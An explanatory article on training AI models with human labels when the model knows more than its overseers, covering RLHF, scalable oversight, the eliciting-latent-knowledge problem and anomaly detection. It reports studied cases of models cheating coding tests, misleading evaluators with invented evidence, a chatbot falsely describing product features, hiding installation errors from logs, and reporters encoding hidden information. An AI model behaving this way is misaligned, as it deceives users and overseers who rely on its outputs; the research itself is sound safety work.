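# Training AI systems on human-verified labels when the model knows more than its overseers

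## How human labels train a model, and where checking runs out

Companies train AI language models partly on human judgments, called labels. People write sample answers, rank the model's answers, or mark them right or wrong, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to fit these labels. This works well as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. But models now have knowledge and skills that the people available to check them lack, so people can verify labels for only part of what a model does, and some of the other labels are wrong.

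An overseer is the person, team or weaker model that judges a model's outputs and supplies its training labels. Ground truth is the correct answer, whether or not any overseer knows it. A verified label is one that an overseer has checked well enough to trust, whereas many labels only record an overseer's opinion. A hard-to-check case is an input on which the available overseers cannot reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one, so whether a case is hard to check depends on who is available. For example, a crowd worker may be unable to judge an answer about drug interactions that a pharmacist could judge easily. If the team can hire a pharmacist, the answer is expensive to check but doesn't count as a hard-to-check case.

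### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts from a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text and that answers badly even though it knows a great deal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which two models were given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had received further training, gave Bush's name and terms of office and stopped.

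The standard method for that further training has three steps, and OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT made it famous. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to supply the labels. In the first step, the contractors wrote demonstrations, which are full answers of the kind a good assistant would give. The training set for this step had about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to predict the contractors' text just as it had earlier learned to predict web pages.

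Writing a good answer is harder than recognizing one, so the second step asked for comparisons. On about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst, and each ranking yielded a set of pairs. From these pairs the team trained a reward model, a model that learns from human judgments to score outputs. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y). For each pair in which the labeler preferred answer A to answer B, training pushes down the quantity

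−log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gap between two scores therefore stands for the odds that a labeler would pick one answer over the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%.

That formula has no term for ground truth. The reward model learns to predict labelers' choices, and labelers in this project agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labelers with about 70%.

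The third step is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The model writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximize is

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that it gave before this step began. The second term is a charge for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets the price. Without the charge, the algorithm tends to find answers that the reward model scores highly and people would not. The roughly 31,000 prompts in this step carried no human labels at all. So a limited stock of comparisons ends up governing every answer the model tries, including answers to questions on which no labeler ever expressed a view.

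Training on human labels worked very well by the measures of the time. Labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, the rate of invented information fell from 41% to 21%. However, the training labels did not establish that an answer was true. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, and truthfulness first only in the final evaluations. Lambert notes more generally that the preferred answer in a comparison may be incorrect, since every answer on offer may be wrong.

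Developers still use the three steps in 2026, though rarely in a single pass. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production training as a continuing process in which teams revise the preference data, the reward models and the test prompts. The larger change is the rise of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *DéjàQ* (2026) explains that this method replaces the reward model with an automatic check, which returns 1 or 0 after comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against a suite of tests. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference training for reasoning and for agents that carry out tasks.

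According to Lambert, text from stronger models has largely replaced human demonstrations, but leading labs still guard their human preference data as a competitive asset and still need people to establish ground truth and to judge work at the edge of what models can do. Human labels are most likely to be wrong on this last kind of work.

### What a program can settle and what it cannot

By 2026 AI systems were writing mathematical proofs that few people could review. When such a proof is in a formal language like Lean, a program called a proof checker can test each step against the rules of logic, so nobody has to review it line by line. Someone must still read the statement of the theorem, because the checker can't test whether it is the intended theorem, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. A developer can therefore reward correct proofs in training even when no overseer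 could follow them.

Tests for computer code give weaker assurance, since a program can pass its tests and still be wrong, or pass because the model that wrote it cheated. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

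Now suppose that the system which wrote the proof also writes a research plan, a series of experiments meant to establish whether the next model is safe to release. No program can check whether the plan is sound. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks like the proof crisp, because experts agree on what counts as success, and tasks like the research plan fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can reliably recognize a photograph of a bus, for example, even though they can't write down exactly what makes it one. Fuzzy tasks are harder to supervise when human judgment of them is systematically flawed, as it often is for research. Ten papers might each offer evidence that a new model is not covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Together they make a strong case if they are independent, but a much weaker one if they all rest on the same untested assumption about how models behave. A reviewer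 who shares that assumption may never notice it. Physicists gave up the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, after experiments went against it, but a mistaken safety judgment might be discovered only when the model is already in use.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner show how much can be done when results are easier to check. They had AI agents invent training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (caving in to a user's stated belief), and scored each method on public benchmarks. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers chose these failures because benchmarks can score them, and contrasted them with work that is hard to supervise, such as drawing out what a model knows. The distinction is not clear-cut,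 because a language model acting as judge produced some of the benchmark scores.

Scalable oversight is the research field that deals with cases where people can no longer reliably check the labels. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term for cases where the true objective takes too many resources to evaluate often, so training relies on stand-ins that are easier to measure, such as whether an office floor has visible dirt. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) restated it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires.

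The older worry about the cost of human checking has returned as a worry about volume. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They expect the volume to overwhelm reviewers long before experts become unable to understand the content. They also know of no documented case of a leading lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, so most of the evidence on these methods comes from experiments.

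### What a model knows and what it shows

Latent knowledge is information that a model has and can use but does not necessarily state when asked. Bowman and colleagues give the example of medical advice. A large language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, but also a lot of outdated research and amateur opinion, and its answer to a medical question may reflect either. Elicitation is training or prompting that brings out knowledge or ability a model already has.

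In the simplest case, a model that knows a fact would state it if asked properly. For example, it might have offered folk remedies because the prompt invited them, but would give the current clinical view if asked for that. An ability, by contrast, may stay hidden however the model is prompted, until some training brings it out. Lambert reports that base models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of other reasoning tests. Bowman and colleagues define a system as capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as fine-tuning on a modest amount of good data, makes it perform well. They call it misaligned on that task if it is capable but does poorly when simply asked.

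Researchers disagree about how much of training is elicitation. A small open model, OLMoE Instruct, went from an average of 35 to 48 on popular benchmarks when its developers changed only the later stages of training, which suggests that much of the ability was already there. Lambert long favored that reading, but now thinks it applies mainly to light training and less well to the heavy reinforcement learning behind frontier models. The answer affects how good the labels must be, because labels that teach a model something new must contain the new information, while labels that only point it toward something it already knows can probably be few and somewhat flawed.

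Finding out what a model knows is a separate difficulty. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to measure honesty, which requires comparing a model's statements with its beliefs. They couldn't read its beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true. One later approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to predict a property such as whether a statement is true.

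Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe scores three true statements and two false ones, which makes six true-false pairs. If it scores the true statement higher in five of them, its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Someone has to know which statements are true to calculate this, so a high AUROC on statements people can check is not direct evidence of how well the probe works on statements they can't.

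### Three ways to be short of good labels

A team without medical training that wants a model to give sound medical advice might label only the questions whose answers it can look up in a trusted reference work, and get every label right. But a model that has learned to report what it takes to be true (a direct translator) and one that has learned to report what the team would conclude (a human simulator) would score the same on those questions and could answer the others differently. More labels of the same kind would not tell them apart. The team needs different cases, or evidence about how training on easy questions carries over to hard ones.

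The team might instead label every answer by how convincing it sounds. Careless mistakes in these labels would largely average out over thousands of examples, but a steady preference for confident answers would bias the labels in the same direction every time, and the model can learn it as part of the task. Bowkis and colleagues add that training for approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The remedies are to improve the judging or to find training methods that let a model become more accurate than its labels. Work on weak-to-strong generalization aims to find such methods, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave that research problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

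For some questions, nobody on the team can provide even poor labels. The team can then use only the model's own judgments, how well they agree with one another, and the model's internal activity. Elicitation that uses only these is called unsupervised. Its weakness is that a set of answers can be perfectly consistent and still false.

A project often has all three problems at once, in different parts of its data, and mistaking one for another wastes money. For example, if a team's labelers share a blind spot, paying them for more labels produces more of the same error.

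A team planning such training should first ask what other rules would fit its labels equally well, and which wrong answers its overseers tend to reward. Its labeling budget will not cover verifying everything, so it must then choose which examples to verify. Where verified labels run out, the team can train on labels from a weaker supervisor or from the model itself. It can also help the overseers judge answers by giving them AI critics that point out flaws, or by having models argue opposite sides in front of them. Another option is to train the model to report what it knows, or to read its activations with a probe. Whichever methods it uses, the team needs a test on cases where somebody knows the ground truth but the people supplying the labels do not. It should set those cases aside before training begins.

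## Why correct labels do not settle which rule the model learns

Even when every training label is correct, a perfect score on the training questions does not show whether a model has become a direct translator, which reports what it believes to be true, or a human simulator, which reports what its overseers would conclude. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave this problem its name, often shortened to ELK, and its standard example.

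### The vault and the diamond

A vault holds a diamond, and a camera films the room. An AI system runs the vault's locks, traps and other devices, which are too complicated for a person to operate. The system's predictor model takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video they would approve of.

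Some of those actions would not protect the diamond. They might swap it for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues doubted that they would keep working as the plans grew more sophisticated, so they turned to the predictor instead. If it correctly predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond because someone has put up a picture, then its calculations must account for the picture somewhere, which means the predictor has latent knowledge of the tampering.

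To get at that knowledge, the team adds a reporter, an extra part of the model that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Nobody can reliably answer these questions for the complicated plans, so the team trains the reporter on scenes in which a much weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The team hopes that the reporter's answers will stay truthful on plans that people can't follow.

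Christiano and colleagues described how training on correct labels could fail. They assumed that the predictor and the people each represent the world as a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag". One rule the model could learn, the direct translator, searches the predictor's variables for the diamond and gives the matching human value. Another, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and reports that belief.

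The two rules agree on the training scenes, but they give different answers when the stronger AI takes over and its plan replaces the diamond with a perfect fake between two frames of video. The direct translator gives the answer that the diamond is no longer in the room, while the human simulator gives the answer that it is. If the team uses the simulator's answers to choose among plans, a plan that fools people completely scores as well as one that keeps the diamond safe.

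Christiano and colleagues had the same doubt about language models. As these models improve, it becomes harder to tell whether their outputs reflect their own conclusions or predict what a person would say.

### Counting the labels

Suppose the predictor knows the right answer to all 1,000 training questions. If all 1,000 labels are correct and the overseers could judge every case, both rules match every label.

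Suppose instead that the overseers always miss one kind of fake, which makes 100 of the 1,000 labels wrong. The human simulator reproduces the mistake and matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator gives the true answer each time and matches only 900. Since training adjusts the model to fit the labels, it now favors the simulator.

The two rules score differently only because these errors are predictable. If the 100 wrong labels were careless slips, neither rule could predict them, and both would score about 90%. To favor the translator, the team needs correct labels on cases that would fool the overseers.

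| The 1,000 training labels | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct, on cases the overseers can judge | 100% | 100% | Neither |
| 100 wrong because of a predictable human error | 90% | 100% | Human simulator |
| 100 wrong at random | About 90% | About 90% | Neither |
| All correct, with 100 on cases that would fool the overseers | 100% | 90% | Direct translator |

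Even a few predictable errors could matter. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, the team can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000, since the whole set may then contain no errors. They suggested several ways to reach that rate. The team could penalize an answer only when another is clearly better, and it could have an AI critic point out how a label might be mistaken, so that people leave doubtful cases unlabeled. It could also look for the few examples that influence the reporter unusually strongly, and relabel or discard them.

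They assume perfect labels for most of their report anyway, because the tie in the top row of the table remains even then. Inductive bias breaks the tie. This is the tendency of a training method to learn some rules more readily than others that fit the data equally well.

### Proposals and counterexamples

ARC studied the problem on paper, as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible predictor, including how it works inside, and a bad reporter that the strategy could produce from it. The builder can reply that this scenario contradicts itself or that the strategy would work in it. If neither is true, the builder has to propose another strategy.

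The breaker needs a story in which the model understands a plain question, knows the answer and gives a clearly wrong one, but doesn't have to show that the story is likely. Silly rules don't count, such as answering correctly unless the year is 2022 and then saying "banana", because ordinary methods that favor simpler rules should exclude them. The builder's strategy also can't require far more computation than training the predictor, because it couldn't compete with training without it.

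Christiano and colleagues set the standard this high because they feared that methods that work on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning. By that standard, a single counterexample is enough to reject a strategy, but a team can learn very little from it about how often the strategy would fail on the models they train.

### Using better-informed labelers

One strategy tries to supply the labels in the bottom row of the table. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the label wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

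The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer, one who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels whenever the predictor has understood the trick. But it fails when the AI exploits something no person knows about, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

The builder can respond by using AI assistants to teach the operator more science, but this may cost too much even if the assistants are perfectly honest. Training might produce a network that predicts how proteins fold long before anyone could afford a system that explains why they fold that way. The vault's AI could then have knowledge that the assistants could not teach the operator within the budget.

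As a last resort, people could adopt whatever model of the world predicts the video best, even if a training algorithm found it. But that model might have no variable for "diamond". People would still need to work out which parts of it bear on their question, which is the problem they started with. Christiano and colleagues call this task of matching a model's concepts to human ones "ontology identification".

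### Penalizing complex or slow reporters

Another approach keeps the labels and changes the inductive bias. A penalty on complexity should favor the direct translator over the human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only has to locate a few human concepts in the predictor.

It does so only while the predictor is fairly simple. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million parameters, and the translator takes 2 million for a predictor that represents the world as solid objects. A larger predictor might represent it as atoms or fields, and finding a diamond among these could take 20 million. The simulator would still take 10 million, because people haven't changed. The penalty would now favor the wrong rule. (These numbers are invented, but the argument needs only one cost that stays fixed and another that can grow.)

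A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The predictor has already worked out what happens in the vault, so the translator can look up the result, while the simulator must work out what a human would believe after watching the video. But the penalty could still favor the simulator if the predictor is very large and the training questions are easy for people, because looking things up in a network of ten trillion variables may take longer than simulating a person's answer. Christiano and colleagues left open the possibility that a carefully chosen set of hard questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

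Another approach is to penalize a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's calculations. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a thief takes the diamond, whereas the simulator normally has to wait for the final video. But the order can reverse if a thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and will steal it only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe still depends on what the thief does next. The simulator can therefore give its dishonest answer before the translator can give an honest one.

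### Rewarding answers that the video does not determine

The human simulator uses only what people can see, so it has to give the same answer for two scenes with identical video, even if one has the real diamond and the other has a fake. The direct translator gives different answers for the two scenes, so the team might reward a reporter whose answers are hard to predict from the observations.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) gives a reporter that guesses at random as the counterexample. Suppose that people who saw a certain kind of video would put the chance of hidden tampering at 1%, and that 10 of 1,000 such scenes do involve tampering. The translator reports those 10. The bad reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness and reports tampering in 10 scenes unrelated to the real ones. Its answers are just as hard to predict from the video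 as the translator's. On the labeled scenes, people are sure what happened, so the bad reporter never needs to guess and training does not penalize it.

A stronger version of the strategy rewards answers only if they help a second AI with some task, such as working out the predictor's internal state. Random guesses seem useless for that, but a reporter could encode information in its choice of words. If the team allows only short, fixed answers, the reporter could still encode information in its answers to questions that the video leaves open, such as whether tampering has occurred.

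### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, ARC invited outsiders to submit proposals. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win a prize if it got past all the counterexamples ARC had listed so far, even if it did not solve the problem. ARC published the main families of proposals with the counterexample to each.

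One winning idea used continuity, penalizing sudden jumps in the answers. Imagine a thief who puts a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter. At some speed the whole movement fits between two frames, and the human simulator's answer suddenly flips from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator's answer hardly changes. The penalty would catch this flip if similar internal states of the predictor represent similar situations, but they may not. For example, a predictor could store its picture of the world as sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the sentence but makes it describe a very different situation.

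Other entrants proposed training the model on the judgments of a series of increasingly careful overseers, hoping it would extrapolate from them to the truth. ARC replied that the model might instead learn to imitate an overseer somewhat more careful than any in the training data, who could still be fooled. The same objection applies to any plan that improves human judgment step by step and relies on the model to extrapolate from there to the truth.

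The Alignment Research Center reported that several entries contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and the proposals were more similar than it had expected. This is some evidence that the obvious ideas had been covered, but weaker evidence that no good idea exists, because most entrants had started from the same report.

If they had to act now, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as suspect if even one of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails on unfamiliar cases will most likely say what people would have said, so a single report of tampering deserves attention. A majority vote would ignore that report. The approach stops working if they train any reporter to raise alarms or to disagree for the sake of variety.

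### Objections

Some researchers object that the arithmetic treats training as a search for whichever rule scores highest. In practice, training makes many small changes, each of which strengthens the calculations that led to a rewarded answer. If a model's early correct answers come from calculations that put its own understanding of the world into words, reward will strengthen those calculations. The model might then never develop a human simulator, even if some labels are wrong and the simulator would score higher.

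This is a fair point against anyone who claims that training *must* produce the simulator, but Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which of two equally good rules training would find. The question then becomes which path forms first. In a language model, either could, because the model has already learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what people say.

Some of the prize entries, built on a similar hope, would train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, so that an honest reporter needs only a small update each time. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that develops a completely new way of representing the world alongside the old one. The direct translator then has to learn to translate the new representation from scratch, while the human simulator can keep using the video as before. The resulting reporter could be honest about whatever the model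 represents in the old way and give the answers people would give about the rest.

Another objection is that direct translation may be the easier rule to learn in real networks. Christiano and colleagues thought this plausible, since a predictor has to understand a scene anyway and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer. ARC later studied small test worlds and saw very little reason to expect the simulator to be easier to learn in them. One was a grid with two simple cameras, in which a robot can push a diamond and some rocks around before a robber tries to push the diamond off the edge. Probes that recover correct answers from a model's activations also give the objection some support. But in all these cases people know the truth, and translation may be simple. The counterexample about complexity concerns predictors whose concepts differ much more from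 ours, and nobody yet knows how large that difference will become.

What a model knows may also have no exact translation into human concepts. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they could not say precisely what the direct translator should compute, or even why a correct translation should exist. In their example, overseers who believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, question a model that knows about viruses. Ten people fall ill after a party, and the overseers ask whether there was miasma. Answering "yes" would endorse a false theory, but "no" would suggest to the overseers that nothing at the party had spread the illness. Christiano and colleagues leaned toward "yes" because something real lay behind the pattern, but toward "no" if a poisoner had caused it.

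*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* deals with ambiguous questions mainly by limiting the problem to questions whose answer would be plain to anyone who understood what had happened, such as whether the camera shows the actual room. It suggests that honest answers to these might be enough for safety, because if it has become unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. That seems reasonable when the question is whether a diamond is still in the room or a person is still alive, but it is less helpful to a team that wants to know whether a research plan is sound, because experts may disagree about what "sound" means.

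Even for a plain question, several ways of matching words to a large predictor's internal quantities could fit every training label, because the predictor contains so many of them. The model might wrongly match "diamond" to something that merely accompanied the diamond in every training scene. More varied scenes would expose some of these errors, but only if the team thinks of the right variations.

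### Work since the prize

Later in 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed a plan that tries to avoid translation by checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. The team collects scenes in which the diamond really does stay put and looks in the predictor's inner workings for an explanation of why it keeps predicting a steady image. Normally the image is steady because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a perfect fake, the image is just as steady, but that explanation no longer fits because the steadiness now comes from the thief's skill. The system would flag the scene even if nobody understood the theft.

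For this plan ARC needed a definition of "explanation" that demands less than a mathematical proof. The Alignment Research Center's *Formalizing the presumption of independence* starts from the default assumption that two quantities are unrelated, so that the average of their product equals the product of their averages:

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y]

Suppose two cameras each show a diamond in half of all scenes. The default estimate treats the cameras as independent, so both should show a diamond in a quarter of scenes. If both in fact show one in half of scenes, the natural explanation is that they are looking at the same diamond. An explanation in this sense is an argument that corrects the default estimate, and later arguments can revise the estimate again.

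The plan can raise false alarms. An honest AI might protect the diamond with a device that never appeared in the training scenes, and the diamond would then stay on camera for an unusual reason too. Someone has to say which unusual reasons are harmless. ARC also warned that finding explanations for large networks might be impossible.

Others have tried the idea on language models. EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes training models to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice" and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob", then trying to detect the switch without labels. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes using internal features of such models to flag suspicious training signals so that people could investigate or discard them.

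Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes ARC's current plan, which is to find explanations for how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and build those predictions into a better training objective. For example, this approach might predict that a model will tell the truth only when it believes it is in training.

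The plan assumes that every such behavior has a good explanation and that finding one is not much harder than training the network. Christiano thinks the first assumption is very likely true but gives the second less than even odds. In the 2021 report, he put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%. The 2026 estimate of about 10% is for a different outcome, that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

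## What happens when evaluators reward wrong answers

In theory, training on labels with predictable mistakes favors a model that reports what its overseers would conclude. To measure the harm, researchers need tasks where they know the right answers but the human evaluators judging the model's outputs often don't. The best-known measurement dates from 2024, and another team later found serious faults in it.

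### Higher approval without higher accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward model built on human judgments. One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Readers without a time limit had already determined the correct answer. Another wrote Python programs for problems with an average of 34 tests each.

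For the questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For the programs, the team had too few human judgments to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had written two or three simple tests, so the team imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

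Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the answers. They had three minutes per question and could read the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The team paid evaluators more for correct judgments and did not tell them whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

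| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely rose in any of the three. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They kept trying, using the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540).

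The trained model invented more believable evidence and stuck to one side of the argument. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. When the team rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models misled evaluators much less.

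### The faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wrote *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* after setting out to build on this work. They found that the training code cut each passage to about 482 tokens, which by GPT-4o's estimate made 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passage. The model being trained could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognize it, but a persuasive argument still scored well. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

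They then reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but without the full passage, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design and realistic for human evaluation, but their paper had not mentioned it.

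The human measurements still have some value, since people with the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers. But they come from a model that seldom had the information to be right, so they provide little evidence about a model that knows more than its overseers. For that model, honesty may be the easiest way to win approval whenever the overseers can recognize a right answer.

### Damage in later experiments

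*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots built on Llama 2 and Llama 3 that had access to the features of three products, while the shopper, played by a larger language model, did not. Training rewarded the chatbot for satisfying the shopper at the end of the conversation. The team scored the shopper's real benefit as −1 for a product that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. In the main test, satisfaction rose throughout training while the average benefit fell below zero. One chatbot described two products as having 8K resolution when neither did, even though it had the correct specifications. Because the shoppers were simulated, the result shows what this kind of reward can teach a chatbot, but not how often real customers would be misled.

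Wrong labels can also harm a model that is trained to imitate them. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained three base models on 50,000 answers to questions from educational websites, more than half of them wrong. The models' average scores across six math benchmarks fell from 37.4 to 20.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 20.3 to 16.1 for DeepSeek-Math-7B, and from 37.8 to 35.1 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When the team used only answers that GPT-4o had judged correct, all three models scored slightly higher than before training.

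*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) cites this as a case of erroneous human supervision making a model worse than its base model. However, language models had extracted and rewritten the answers, so the errors were not simply those of human labelers. Wrong answers may also explain only part of the loss. Training on the unchecked answers lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a benchmark of school word problems from 85.4 to 59.5, but training on the checked answers also lowered it, to 70.8.

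The share of errors a model can tolerate in its training data seems to depend on how good it already is. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became much less accurate and much less safe when just 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect. It was close to perfect on these tasks before fine-tuning, so it had little to gain. By contrast, *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) found that base models trained on a smaller model's flawed answers became more accurate than the smaller model.

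The next stage, training on comparisons, added little or nothing when the smaller model also made them. Ye and colleagues traced this to the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. A low penalty worked best when the comparisons were accurate. When they were unreliable, a low penalty let the model exploit errors in them, while a high penalty kept it from unlearning the mistakes it had already copied.

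### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator may reason sensibly and still reward the wrong behavior because some of the evidence is out of view. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, gave a mathematical account of this. Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s. The evaluator sees only an observation o(s), such as a log file, and gives each possible sequence s′ a probability B(s′ | o(s)). The apparent value of s is then

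G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) G(s′)

where the sum runs over every sequence s′ that the evaluator considers possible. If G_obs is higher than G, the evaluator overestimates what happened, and if it is lower, the evaluator underestimates it. Training on these judgments favors whatever has the highest apparent value on average.

Lang and colleagues defined two failures, both relative to the truly best behavior. *Deceptive inflation* means that the AI's behavior looks better than the best behavior does and the evaluator overestimates it by more. *Overjustification* means that the AI's behavior is worse than the best behavior but the evaluator underestimates it by less, so the AI in effect gives up real value to look good. They proved that at least one of these failures must occur if the same events always produce the same observation and training picks a behavior that is not truly best over one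 that is.

In one example, an AI has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1, and can try to install another program, CUDA. Success brings the total to 11, and a visible failure brings it to −4. The AI can also suppress error messages to hide a failure. This brings the total to −5, because the user dislikes concealment, but the log looks the same as if the AI had stopped after installing the driver.

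Suppose the installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees such a log thinks the AI is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure. The evaluator then values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. Hiding errors has an apparent value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, but its true value is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3. Showing errors has an apparent and true value of 3.5, so training picks the worse option, an outcome called deceptive inflation.

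Now suppose that the installation works only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping is best, but it looks very bad to the evaluator. Training leads to overjustification, in which the AI makes an attempt that will probably fail because a visible failure at least proves that it is not hiding one.

| Behavior after installing the driver | True value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% suspicion) | True value (10% success) | Apparent value (90% suspicion) |
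|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

### Why more labels fix only some errors

In this model, even evaluators who see everything choose somewhat erratically. This does no lasting harm because, with unlimited comparisons, how often they prefer one outcome to another reveals the true difference in value. But when evaluators can't see everything and hold mistaken beliefs about what they're missing, even unlimited comparisons reveal only how the outcomes look to them.

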